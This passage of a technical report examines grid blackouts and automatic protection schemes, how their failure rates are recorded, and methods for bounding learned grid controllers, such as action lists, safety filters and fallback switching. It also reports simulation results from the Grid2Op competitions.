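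The cascade of generator trips was already well under way when load shedding began, so load shedding did not start the collapse. It is uncertain how much it added in the last few seconds. The panel's simulations suggest that more inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency but would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Action before 12:33 would have had a better chance of working. Rouco calculates that, at one substation in the south, the grid could have lost 1,268 megawatts of generation before voltage rose out of control. The first three trips in Rouco's account removed 1,635 megawatts. With five gas-fired units running in Andalusia, as on 30 April, the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts. Endesa and Iberdrola, which own power stations, commissioned this work, and Rouco blames a shortage of conventional generators with voltage control. Red Eléctrica's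 *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) instead stresses that the conventional generators already running did not control voltage adequately. The official panel, led by experts from two unaffected operators, found no single cause. The factors it lists include poor voltage support from conventional generators, renewable plants that did not respond to voltage, and reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) that staff had to switch by hand.

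The panel recommended extending defence plans to cover fast voltage changes. It also called for load-shedding relays to account for small generators, for example by not opening feeders that are exporting power.

### Three kinds of failure

These events combine three kinds of failure, and each needs a different remedy. A component can be broken or wrongly set. A scheme can work as set but face conditions its designers did not study. Schemes that are each sound can also cause harm when they act together.

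| Event | Broken or wrongly set component | Conditions outside the design | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 2019 | Alarm text too long for the program, at both centres | None reported | None reported |
| Pacific Southwest, 2011 | None apparent in the two schemes | Coordinator unaware of one scheme | One scheme raised the current that triggered another |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Relays in Scotland set to the wrong frequency | Loss of twice the reserve held; block sized for a winter peak | Small generators' relays deepened the fall in frequency |
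| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Some generators set to trip at too low a voltage | Frequency-based shedding during a voltage cascade | Each trip raised voltage at other plants |

Tests are best at finding broken components. A technician could have found the wrong setting in Scotland by comparing the relay with the rule book, and triggering one alarm on a test system would have exposed the fault in the AGC software before it reached a control centre. The frozen measurement that misled the German controller in January 2019 also came from a broken component, a link whose failure the duplicate inputs did not reveal.

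Equipment tests would not have revealed the problem with load shedding in Spain and Portugal, because the relays worked. Planners have to find such gaps by simulating a wider range of conditions, and they can never be sure the range is wide enough. The conditions a scheme fails to cover may also be partly known beforehand. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, but Rouco points to large voltage swings on 22 and 24 April, in the week before the collapse. Engineers had seen voltage problems but had not redesigned the defence plans around them. Where planners cannot extend a scheme to cover a condition, operators can try to keep the grid out of that condition, as the Australian operator did when it restricted flows into South Australia.

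Interactions are the hardest to find because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of schemes. Ten schemes form 45 pairs, and 100 schemes form 4,950. Most pairs are too far apart to affect each other, but someone has to know that a scheme exists before ruling it out. A scheme may also interact with a device that isn't classed as a protection scheme. Before the Iberian blackout, operators had set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 megawatts to damp oscillations, and the link was still exporting after load shedding had begun to disconnect Spanish customers. Red Eléctrica defends this setting as highly effective against oscillations.

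North American rules already require owners to look for more than broken parts. After a remedial action scheme operates, Henneberg and Erwin explain, its owner must determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem it was meant to solve, and whether it had any unintended or adverse effect on the grid. Load shedding relays fall under other standards, but the same questions suit them. A review of the Iberian relays would find that the right conditions triggered them and that they responded as designed, but that they did not solve the problem. A review of the S Line scheme would find that it had an unintended or adverse effect on the grid.

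Answering the second question requires a written record of what the scheme should do. E3C could call the Scottish relays wrong because the correct figure, 48.5 hertz, was in the rules. An investigator of a learned controller could replay the recorded measurements through the same network and confirm that it produced the same output. This would rule out a hardware fault or a corrupted file, but the investigator still couldn't tell whether the output was what the designers wanted unless they had stated in advance which outputs were acceptable in those conditions. Limits on the action set and on size would give the investigator at least something definite to check.

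### How many schemes there are

Case reports describe a handful of events. To judge how typical those events are, a reader would want to know how many schemes exist, how often they act and how often they fail.

Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 remedial action schemes in North America. The western region had 282, just over half, and the north-eastern region had 117. The remaining 153 were in six other regions, with only six schemes in the Southwest Power Pool. Long lines between distant power stations and cities are common in the West, so a scheme is an attractive alternative to building another line.

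The total is approximate. The western figure dates from April 2016, but most of the others come from a 2013 NERC report, and the regions used different definitions at the time. A common definition, with fourteen exclusions, took effect in April 2017, so a later total could change without anyone installing or removing a scheme. In 2018, the Western Interstate Energy Board put the number in the West at more than 250, which is compatible with 282 and is not evidence of a decline.

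A count of schemes also gives a small scheme that trips one generator the same weight as the Jim Bridger scheme. A reviewer can use the count to judge how common automatic schemes are, but not how much power they can disconnect.

### Why failure rates are hard to pin down

A scheme needs two failure rates, because a single percentage of "incorrect operations" mixes failures to act with false operations. For dependability, the rate is the number of failures to act divided by the number of times the scheme should have acted. For security, it is the number of false operations divided by the time the scheme spent armed.

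The rules on what to count matter as much as the arithmetic. North American owners do not have to record an incorrect operation if one of two redundant systems fails and the other handles the event satisfactorily, or if a scheme fails to arm but no contingency follows. These rules make sense for judging the effect on the grid, but they mean a scheme could have a faulty half for years and still have a perfect record. A reviewer who wanted early warning of trouble would also need a record of near misses.

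Successes are hard to count for a different reason. Owners must analyse every operation, but they have to send the analysis to the reliability coordinator only if it reveals a deficiency. The coordinator therefore receives reports of failures, but the records of successes, which are also needed to calculate a failure rate, may stay in the owners' files.

Surveys can collect some of this information. The engineering organisations IEEE and CIGRE have surveyed the owners of such schemes across many companies and countries. However, a survey can produce a meaningful failure rate only if the owners all count operations, failures and near misses in the same way, and remember or have recorded the events in which nothing went wrong.

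Even perfect records would leave a lot of uncertainty about one scheme, because most schemes rarely act. Suppose a scheme has acted correctly *n* times without a failure. The highest failure probability *p* that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With 20 correct operations, *p* is 13.9%, so the true failure rate could be as high as about one in seven. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 correct operations in a row, or about 300 years at one operation a year.

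Pooling the records of 299 similar schemes would provide the same number of operations in one year. But the result would be a group average, which would apply to a particular scheme only if that scheme resembled the others. A new learned controller would have no similar group with records to pool. Its owner could test it on thousands of simulated events, but those tests would not show how closely the simulated events resemble real ones.

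False operations are easier to notice across many schemes than at one company. If each of 552 schemes operated falsely once in 50 years, North America would have about 11 false operations a year. A company with five schemes would see about one per decade, and its engineers could reasonably believe they had no problem.

Load shedding is even rarer. E3C found only one earlier event in 25 years, on 27 May 2008, in which coincident losses of generation caused disruption on the scale of August 2019. If such events are independent and equally likely every year, two in 25 years is consistent with a true average anywhere from one every three and a half years to one a century. But each event tests many relays at once, so experience provides much better evidence about individual relays than about whole programmes.

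### What the records leave out

Investigators often lack the measurements they need. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) highlights two gaps that the panel acknowledged in the Iberian report. The owners of some generating plants had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why those plants tripped. The order of many events is also uncertain, because they happened close together and the clocks that timed them did not agree precisely enough. In Britain, the owner of Little Barford never found out why two speed readings from its steam turbine disagreed, although that disagreement caused the first trip there.

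Official categories can also hide the cause of an event. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, so the scale recorded a blackout but no overvoltage violation in Spain. The oscillations earlier that day didn't count as violations either. Someone searching the incident statistics for voltage problems could miss the most severe one in the record.

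Counting megawatts leaves out much of the harm to customers. In Britain the longest interruption lasted 45 minutes, but the effects on the railways continued for two days. Two classes of train shut down when frequency fell, although load shedding had not cut their power, and some could not restart until an engineer arrived. Train companies cancelled 371 services. The relays did disconnect two hospitals and Newcastle airport, which switched to backup supplies.

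The biggest gap in these records is the harm that schemes prevent. When a scheme works, the record shows what it disconnected but not the blackout that might have followed without it. Case reports make this gap worse because investigators write them mostly about days when a lot went wrong. A scheme that trips one generator and keeps a region supplied may get only a short internal report.

Whether shedding saved energy depends on how likely a larger outage would have been without it, and a rough calculation gives the threshold. The British relays disconnected about 900 megawatts for at most 45 minutes, so customers lost no more than 675 megawatt-hours. In the 2011 blackout in the Pacific Southwest, customers lost more than 30,000 megawatt-hours. If the alternative in Britain had been an outage of that size, shedding would have saved energy on average as long as the chance of such an outage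 was above about 2%. With frequency at 48.8 hertz and a second gas turbine about to stop, most engineers would put the chance higher. But nobody can observe that probability, and simulations of the alternative depend on the same models of small generators that had given wrong predictions for this event.

The same uncertainty affects the choice between load shedding and more reserve. In 2018–19, British consumers paid over £270 million for frequency response and reserve. E3C asked the operator to assess whether paying for more would be worthwhile, given how rarely two large sources fail together. Consumers would pay for the extra reserve every year to guard against an event that had happened twice in a quarter of a century.

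## Theory: what can be guaranteed about a limited learned controller

A planner can prove something useful about a learned controller without knowing how it makes decisions. The proof requires a complete list of the actions the controller can take, a complete list of the conditions in which it is armed, and a device outside the controller that enforces both lists.

### A test that ignores the controller

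Let *C* be the set of armed conditions, where each condition is a state of the grid together with any contingency that has just occurred. Let *A* be the action set, with "do nothing" as one of its entries. *F*(*c*, *a*) is everything the grid might do after action *a* in condition *c*, allowing for uncertainty about demand and the like, and *S* is all the behaviour that planners consider acceptable. Suppose that

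*F*(*c*, *a*) ⊆ *S* for every *c* in *C* and every *a* in *A*.

If the planner has checked every action in the list *A* in every condition *c* where the controller can be armed, and found none that causes unacceptable harm, then no single choice by a controller limited to *A* can cause such harm in those conditions. This holds for a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator, and retraining doesn't affect it. It also holds when a frozen measurement misleads the controller, because the controller must still choose from the list. The arming logic does need correct measurements, because it could otherwise arm the controller in a condition that nobody studied.

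With 25 armed conditions and 40 actions, the planner has 1,000 cases to simulate. At one minute each, that takes about 17 hours.

NERC's inadvertent-operation test covers only the malfunction of a single component, but a learned controller can choose badly when every component is working properly. The planner has to check each action separately, because the largest action isn't always the worst. For example, tripping 300 megawatts of generation and 300 megawatts of load together keeps the two in balance, but a controller that can trip either one alone could trip only the generation and leave the grid 300 megawatts short.

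The simulations must include other automatic schemes. NERC's standard, *PRC-012-2* (2023), requires planners to check that a scheme avoids adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. Without models of those systems, the 1,000 cases would miss a sequence of events like the one in the Pacific Southwest in 2011.

### Several actions in a row

A grid that can survive losing any one generator may still collapse after losing three. If the controller can act three times in a row, with all 40 actions available each time, there are 25 × 40³ = 1.6 million sequences. Simulating them all at one minute each would take about three years.

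Limits on the number and rate of actions bring the count back down:

| Limit | What the planner simulates | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Three actions in any sequence | Every sequence | 1,600,000 |
| Three different actions, where order has no effect | Every set of up to three | 248,000 |
| One action, then a lockout | Every single action | 1,000 |
| At most 150 MW of load at one site, in blocks of 50 MW | Totals of 0, 50, 100 and 150 MW | 100 |

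Planners can ignore the order of actions for slow problems, such as a line heating up, but not for generators that may fall out of step within a second. The last row counts only the total amount disconnected, so it also suits only slow problems.

The lockout can cover any number of actions if the controller may be re-armed only when the grid has returned to one of the 25 studied conditions. Each new action then starts from a condition in the table, so the original 1,000 cases still apply. A dispatcher could make this check, or a timer could keep the controller disarmed until the grid has settled and a separate device has confirmed the condition.

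Physics can also reduce the number of cases a planner has to check. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) calls a system robustly safe if it avoids every unsafe state under every possible sequence of inputs. The inputs in the paper are disturbances, but a planner can treat an unknown controller's commands the same way. The paper studies monotone systems, in which a higher state or a higher input never leads to a lower state afterwards. In such a system, if each command changes the flow on a line by between −50 and +50 megawatts, and only high flow is dangerous, the planner can check just +50 every time. Alavi and colleagues used this property to certify a simulated traffic network with 1,000 states. Grids are often harder to check. Disconnecting customers raises both frequency and voltage, which can fix one problem and worsen the other,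 as in Spain. A planner would therefore have to check both extremes for both quantities, and may find that the worst case lies somewhere between them.

### Commands on a continuous scale

A battery controller that can order any output between −50 and 50 megawatts has infinitely many possible actions, so planners cannot check them one by one. They can instead use reachability analysis to calculate a region containing every path the grid could take, and then check that the region stays within the limits.

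*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) does this for two standard test grids in which a supervisory controller adjusts the settings of ordinary generator controls. One mode of the calculation treats the supervisory controller's command as an unknown signal that can vary in any way within its limits. A certificate obtained in this mode would hold for any controller that respects those limits, over many decisions as well as one.

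They certified voltage on a grid with four generators for 1.5 seconds, and frequency on one with ten generators for 2.5 seconds. On the larger grid, frequency stayed within 0.1 hertz of normal, where the limit was 0.5 hertz, and the calculation took about eight minutes. The paper doesn't say whether these results came from the unknown-signal mode or from another mode that assumes a command of zero. If they came from the zero-command mode, the certificates only cover a supervisory controller that does nothing. Both certificates assume a mild disturbance, a 2% rise in load with 1% forecast uncertainty. The researchers first tried a much wider class of disturbances, but it included load swings thousands of times larger than any realistic one.

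### Failure to act

If the grid needs corrective action after a contingency, "do nothing" is unacceptable and the controller fails the test. A controller passes in full only if the grid can do without it, which is the same restriction NERC places on limited-impact schemes.

For any other controller, the planner needs a separate argument in two parts. The action set must contain a remedy for every condition:

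for every *c* in *C*, there is some *a* in *A* with *F*(*c*, *a*) ⊆ *S*.

The controller, or something backing it up, must then choose such an action in time. The planner can use the 1,000 results to check that each condition has at least one action that passed, but not to check that the controller will choose it, and the controller may never do so. The planner could remove "do nothing" from the list in those conditions, install a conventional scheme alongside the controller, or prove something about the network itself.

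### Restricting the action set

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 cases fail, and they involve 12 of the 40 actions. The planner could delete those 12 actions under every condition, which would leave 28 actions and 700 permitted pairs of condition and action. A separate list of permitted actions for each condition would keep all 940 pairs that passed, but some device would then have to identify the condition correctly before applying the list.

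Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the use of such condition-dependent lists action masking. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is verified as safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. If the network would choose *a* with probability π(*a*|*s*), the masked controller chooses it with probability

π*ₘ*(*a*|*s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) π(*a*|*s*) / Σ*_b* φ(*s*, *b*) π(*b*|*s*).

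For example, if a network gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

For repeated decisions, an action has to meet a stricter condition. Every state it might lead to must be acceptable and must itself offer at least one safe action. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that a system that starts in a state with a safe action will then always have one. The condition rules out, for instance, an action that relieves a line now by using up the last reserve needed for the next contingency.

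The proof requires a model that covers everything the real grid might do. Planners can allow for uncertainty by widening the range of outcomes in the model, but this also rules out some harmless actions. A reviewer has to check the table of permitted actions, the model that produced it, and the device that enforces it. The device only looks up a row, so computing time is rarely a problem. The controller cannot use any action that planners left out, even if it would be the best response to an event they did not foresee.

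### A filter that picks the nearest permitted action

A safety filter lets the controller propose any command and changes it only if it is not permitted. If the controller proposes *u*ₚ, the filter issues the permitted command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*ₚ)².

Many filters define "permitted" with a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A command is permitted if

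d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin *h* may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the grid can approach the edge without crossing it.

The 60-hertz grid from the section on load shedding, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, gives a simple example. Let *d* be the power deficit and *u* the output of a battery, both as fractions of the system rating. Frequency then changes at 7.5 × (*u* − *d*) hertz per second. To keep it above 59.5 hertz, set *h* = *f* − 59.5, which makes the condition

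7.5(*u* − *d*) ≥ −γ(*f* − 59.5).

With a deficit of 10% and γ = 1 per second, the filter requires the following:

| Frequency | Fastest permitted fall | Minimum battery output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60.0 Hz | 0.5 Hz/s | 3.3% |
| 59.7 Hz | 0.2 Hz/s | 7.3% |
| 59.5 Hz | 0 | 10% |

If the controller proposes 8% at 59.7 hertz, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it proposes 5%, the filter raises it to 7.3%.

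If the battery can deliver only 6%, no command satisfies the condition at 59.7 hertz, and the guarantee fails. Albustami and colleagues prove an exact test for this. If the most helpful command within the limits doesn't satisfy the inequality, no other command will. The test covers one safety condition at a time, so two conditions that each pass may still require conflicting commands. When their filter can't meet a condition, it issues a compromise command and records the shortfall, which they use to calculate how far the grid might go outside its limits. In one simulated generator trip, frequency crossed its limit even with the filter, because the filter wasn't allowed to adjust the governors enough.

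A smaller cap on size therefore makes a wrong command less harmful, but it also gives the filter less power to prevent harm that starts elsewhere.

The example also assumes that the filter knows the inertia and the deficit. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) first design an ideal filter that keeps frequency within its limits but needs measurements from the whole system. They then derive a local version for each inverter, which uses only the local frequency and its rate of change, and prove a bound on how far the grid can depart from the ideal response under this version. The local filter may let frequency cross the limit by an amount that depends on measurement errors, changes in load and the filter's speed. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) points out that calculating the rate of change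 directly can amplify noise, a problem that also affects rate-of-fall relays. It also lists as an open question whether the grid stays stable when filters interact with different devices.

Computing time matters more for a filter than for a table. Albustami and colleagues allowed 20 milliseconds per step. In the hardest case on the ten-generator grid, their filter averaged 15 milliseconds but peaked at 87, and the slow steps came during the most difficult part of the disturbance. A reviewer should ask which command the grid receives when the filter is late, and should also check the barrier function, the model and whether a permitted command exists in every armed condition.

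Some filters simulate only one step ahead and do not check the replacement action. The filter in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action and replaces it with "do nothing" if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. After forced line outages, the highest loading still averaged 114% with one controller that used this filter. This is consistent with the theory, because doing nothing can be unsafe when a line is already overloaded or about to be.

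A filter usually leaves the controller more freedom than a fixed list, because it intervenes only near a limit. But frequency support is most valuable near a limit, and *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) identifies a gap in understanding how much filters might restrict the services that batteries and similar resources provide to the grid.

### Switching to a fallback controller

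The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller with a simpler fallback controller and a switch between them. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses the same idea. Its fallback is a predefined roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. Suppose an island grid depends on a battery, and the fallback needs 10 megawatt-hours in the battery to supply customers until a diesel generator starts. The recoverable states are those with at least that much charge. If the learned controller makes one decision a minute and can draw at most 60 megawatts, each decision can use up to 1 megawatt-hour, so a simple rule is to switch whenever the charge is below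 11 megawatt-hours. Halving the cap to 30 megawatts would lower this threshold to 10.5, so a tighter limit on the size of its actions lets the learned controller stay in control for longer.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a more precise rule that takes the proposed command into account. They start from a function *h* that is positive only in recoverable states, and predict its value one control period η ahead:

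*ĥ* = *h* + η*h*′ + ½η²*h*″ + …

The derivatives depend on the command. Control passes to the fallback if *ĥ* − λ ≤ 0, where λ is the largest possible error in the prediction, or if the system is so close to the edge of the studied range that λ might no longer be valid. Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state provably stays safe, whatever commands the learned controller proposes.

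For the battery, *h* is the charge in megawatt-hours minus 10, and the prediction is exact, so λ is zero. If the learned controller proposes to draw 60 megawatts for a minute when the charge is 10.8 megawatt-hours, *ĥ* = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the fallback takes over. If it proposes to draw 30 megawatts instead, *ĥ* = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and it keeps control. The simple rule would have switched in both cases.

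Damare and colleagues applied their method to voltage control in a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run by itself. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled a solar inverter, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback. A droop controller adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the power the inverter supplies, so it has only a few settings to review.

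A reviewer has to check the fallback, the recoverable region and the switch, but not the neural network. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switch themselves run correctly. An error in software shared by both controllers, like the alarm message that stopped AGC at two control centres, could disable the protection along with the learned controller. The switch also needs correct measurements. If the charge reading is 2 megawatt-hours too high, the fallback takes over too late to keep customers supplied.

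The recoverable region is the hardest part to establish. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise this region limits every safe switching rule. If they can prove recovery only within a small region, the fallback takes over more often than necessary. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) calculates two regions for inverters after a fault. In the smaller one, a proof guarantees that the inverters return to stable operation. Outside it, a statistical model fitted to detailed simulations estimates the chance that they will. Using the larger region would give a learned controller more room to operate, but the reviewer would have to accept a probability instead of a guarantee.

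Engineers can also avoid proving the whole region in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, which allows the fallback to be a neural network too. But the checks have to finish before each decision, which would be difficult for a scheme that must trip a generator within five cycles.

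Simplex keeps the learned controller out of any state from which the fallback couldn't recover, even if the learned controller could have handled that state safely. If the learned controller is valuable because it can handle conditions that simpler controllers can't, this restriction removes much of its advantage.

### Proving properties of the controller itself

In the methods above, the learned controller can be a black box. Formal verification instead examines the trained network and proves a statement about all its possible inputs.

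One such statement is a bound on the output. Suppose a small network reads two measurements, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and orders

100 × [max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)] megawatts.

Each term in the brackets can be anything from 0 to 1, but the two can't both be positive, so the network can order at most 100 megawatts. A quick method that bounds each term separately gives an upper bound of 200. If the limit is 150, the network never exceeds it, but the quick method can't prove this.

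An exact method considers which terms are zero and which are positive. Two terms have four possible patterns, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out most patterns without examining each one. Even so, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which covers networks that propose generator settings, reports that exact methods scale poorly and usually suit only moderately sized networks that have already been trained. Newer verifiers are faster because they pass linear bounds through the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use one to check stability and safety, and how to use its bounds in training so that the resulting controllers are easier to verify.

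Verification may not be worth the effort for a fixed maximum, since a separate device can cap the output at 150 megawatts without any proof. It is more useful for statements that depend on the grid's condition. For example, a proof that the network always orders at least 100 megawatts when measured frequency is below 59.5 hertz would be evidence that it won't fail to act.

Stability is a property of the network and the grid together. To prove it, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Let *x* be the deviation of frequency from normal, and suppose a controller changes it according to

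*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − *K* tanh(*x*ₖ).

The function tanh, common in neural networks, is an S-shaped curve that lies between zero and the line *y* = *x*. Each step therefore multiplies *x* by 1 − *Kr*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. If *K* is between 0 and 2, this factor is between −1 and 1, so *x*² shrinks at every step and the deviation decays to zero. The proof uses only the region that contains the curve, not its exact shape.

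*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a full network. Its controller lets wind turbines support frequency in a microgrid with diesel generators. An optimiser first calculates good responses to many disturbances, and the neural network learns to imitate them. The grid model is *x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ, where *x* now holds four quantities, such as generator speed and mechanical power. Training searches for a matrix *P* and network weights for which *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* falls at every step.

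This proves that the simplified microgrid returns to balance when nothing disturbs it further, but not that frequency stays within its limits on the way, because the stability condition leaves out the disturbance. The network learns to keep frequency within those limits from the optimiser's examples, and Kamal and colleagues test it in simulations of the full nonlinear microgrid. A reviewer would need to check both the proof and how closely the four-quantity model matches the real equipment. Training also rules out some stable networks, because the search excludes every network for which it can't find a suitable *P*.

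The size of the grid is a harder obstacle. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), which uses a neural network to assess stability, verifies it formally on small systems but only tests it on medium-sized ones. The paper argues that the guarantee almost certainly extends to the medium-sized systems, but it infers this from examples and does not prove it. Albustami and colleagues could prepare the equations for their filter in seconds for the grid with four generators and in minutes for the one with ten, but the preparation did not finish in a practical time for a grid with 140 buses (connection points). A real interconnection has many thousands of buses.

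A proof about the network also applies to only one set of weights, so an operator who retrains the network every month would need a new proof of its stability every month. An action table or an external filter stays valid after retraining as long as the grid hasn't changed.

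## Simulation experiments: what limits cost a learned controller

A shorter action list may improve a trained controller's results even if it leaves out useful actions, because the controller learns by trial and error and can try each action more often when it has fewer to choose from. Only an experiment can show whether this gain outweighs the loss of the useful actions. An ideal controller could never gain from a shorter list, because the best action on a list of 70 is also on any longer list that includes those 70.

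The clearest measurements come from studies of overloaded lines, where many teams have tested controllers in the same simulator. For load shedding and frequency control, calculations on the simple grids from earlier sections show how much a perfect controller could gain and how much of that gain the limits would remove.

### Grid2Op and its competitions

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors write a program, called an agent, that has to keep a simulated grid running. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which advances in five-minute steps.

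Agents mostly act by changing the connections inside substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the metal bars that its lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving some of the connections to the second bar splits the substation in two, which changes the routes power takes through the grid. Switching connections costs almost nothing, whereas a grid operator has to pay generators to change their output. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, which may overload others, and the run ends when part of the grid is cut off. The usual measure of performance is survival time, which *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) defines as the number of steps before a blackout.

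By default, Grid2Op limits every agent to rearranging one substation per step and makes it wait before changing the same substation again. These rules resemble the rate limit and lockout in the theory section, so every controller in the results below already operates under some limits.

The number of possible actions grows very quickly. For a substation with *n* connections, of which *k* are generators, customers or batteries and the rest are lines, there are

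2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵏ − 1)

useful arrangements. Each connection can go on either bar, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements, but swapping the two bars changes nothing, so half of them are duplicates. The term in brackets removes arrangements that leave a generator or customer on a bar with no line. With four lines, one generator and one customer, the formula gives 32 − 3 = 29. Each extra line roughly doubles the number, and a substation with 17 connections can have around 65,000 arrangements by itself. The competition grid with 14 substations has 178 such actions, the one with 36 has 66,810, and the one with 118 has about 73,000.

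### How far competitors cut the list

Most teams discarded nearly all of these actions before training. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares the published agents. Most kept 0.3% to 1.6% of the actions on the grid with 36 substations, and 0.4% to 2.8% on the grid with 118. The usual method was to run many scenarios, simulate every action whenever a line was in danger, and keep the actions that most often came out best. One team used this method in 2020 to cut the set to 208 actions and took second place in one of that year's contests.

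Short lists also made learning less necessary. The second-placed agent in 2021 simulated each of those 208 actions when the grid was in danger and chose the one that left the lowest peak loading. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes this agent as an expert agent based on rules and simulation. The second-placed agent in 2022 searched a list of 314 actions. Its designers had also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on the search with it.

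The competitions give only rough evidence of how much a short list of actions lowers scores, because teams changed several things at once. The team that won in 2022 had finished third a year earlier using the full list. For 2022 it cut the list to 2,000 actions, but it also added a controller for generator output, and the grid was different. Another group extended the list of 208 actions to 508 by adding ones that would still work after the loss of another line. Its score rose from 46.9 to 49.1, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing every scenario safely scores 80. That suggests 208 actions were too few, although the group had also made other improvements.

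More recent work still relies on such restrictions. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports that successful agents typically shorten the action list in advance, simulate actions before taking them, or divide decisions between levels. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, the method known for playing chess and Go, and concluded that reinforcement learning was not enough by itself. Their agent also needed some rules from grid engineering and a reduced set of measurements.

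### Four lists on one grid

Van der Sar and colleagues also ran a comparison on the 14-substation grid, changing only the action list. For each list, they trained a neural network five times from different random starting points and tested it on unseen scenarios, each about four weeks long. For comparison, they ran a search that simulated every action on the list and chose the best one for the next step. They then repeated the tests with an opponent program that disconnected lines.

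The table gives the average share of each scenario that the grid survived. The networks in the last column had also trained against the opponent.

| Actions on the list | Search | Learned | Search, with attacks | Learned, with attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 178 | 100% | 85.7% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 77.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 56.2% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

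An agent that did nothing survived 20.9% of the time without attacks and 1.9% with them.

The search helps to show whether a poor result came from the list of actions or from how the agent learned to use them. With 73 actions, the search still survived almost everywhere, so the list contained enough remedies, and the learned agent's drop to 77.9% must have come from how it learned to use them. Different training settings gave a better overall result with the same 73 actions. With nine actions, both the search and the learned agent failed about halfway through, which suggests that the list lacked remedies the grid needed.

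Even that isn't certain, because the search evaluates actions only one step ahead. In an earlier study that van der Sar and colleagues review, an agent with the same nine actions but a different learning method survived 82% of the time. It may have used actions that looked poor at first but helped later. A designer who tests a limit with only one training method can therefore mistake a weakness of that method for a loss caused by the limit.

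Under attack, both the search and the learned agent did best with the shortest list. Experts had picked its nine actions partly because they leave the grid less vulnerable to losing a line. No agent completed a scenario, though, and the learned agent lasted 1.9 days instead of 1.6. With five training runs per list, a difference this small could be due to chance.

A shorter list of actions also saves time. The search took 488 milliseconds per decision with 178 actions and 32 milliseconds with nine, while the neural network took about two milliseconds with most of the lists. Searching every action would take far longer on the larger grids, which is a good reason to train a network.

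### Acting only when needed

Grid2Op agents usually have an activation threshold, a form of arming that lets the agent act only when the most heavily loaded line exceeds a set share of its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues trained networks with a threshold of 95% and then tested the same networks with other thresholds, so any difference came from the arming rather than the training.

| Agent may act when a line exceeds | Share of scenario survived |
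|---:|---:|
| 80% of its limit | 19.1% |
| 90% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 87.3% |
| 99% | 95.8% |

Stricter arming thresholds improved the result considerably. With the loosest threshold, the trained controller did slightly worse than an agent that never acted, probably partly because it had to make decisions in lightly loaded conditions it had not seen in training. But networks trained and tested at 80% survived only 45% of the time, against 97% for those trained and tested at 99%, so unfamiliar conditions cannot explain everything. A looser threshold also allows more unnecessary actions, each of which can make the grid worse.

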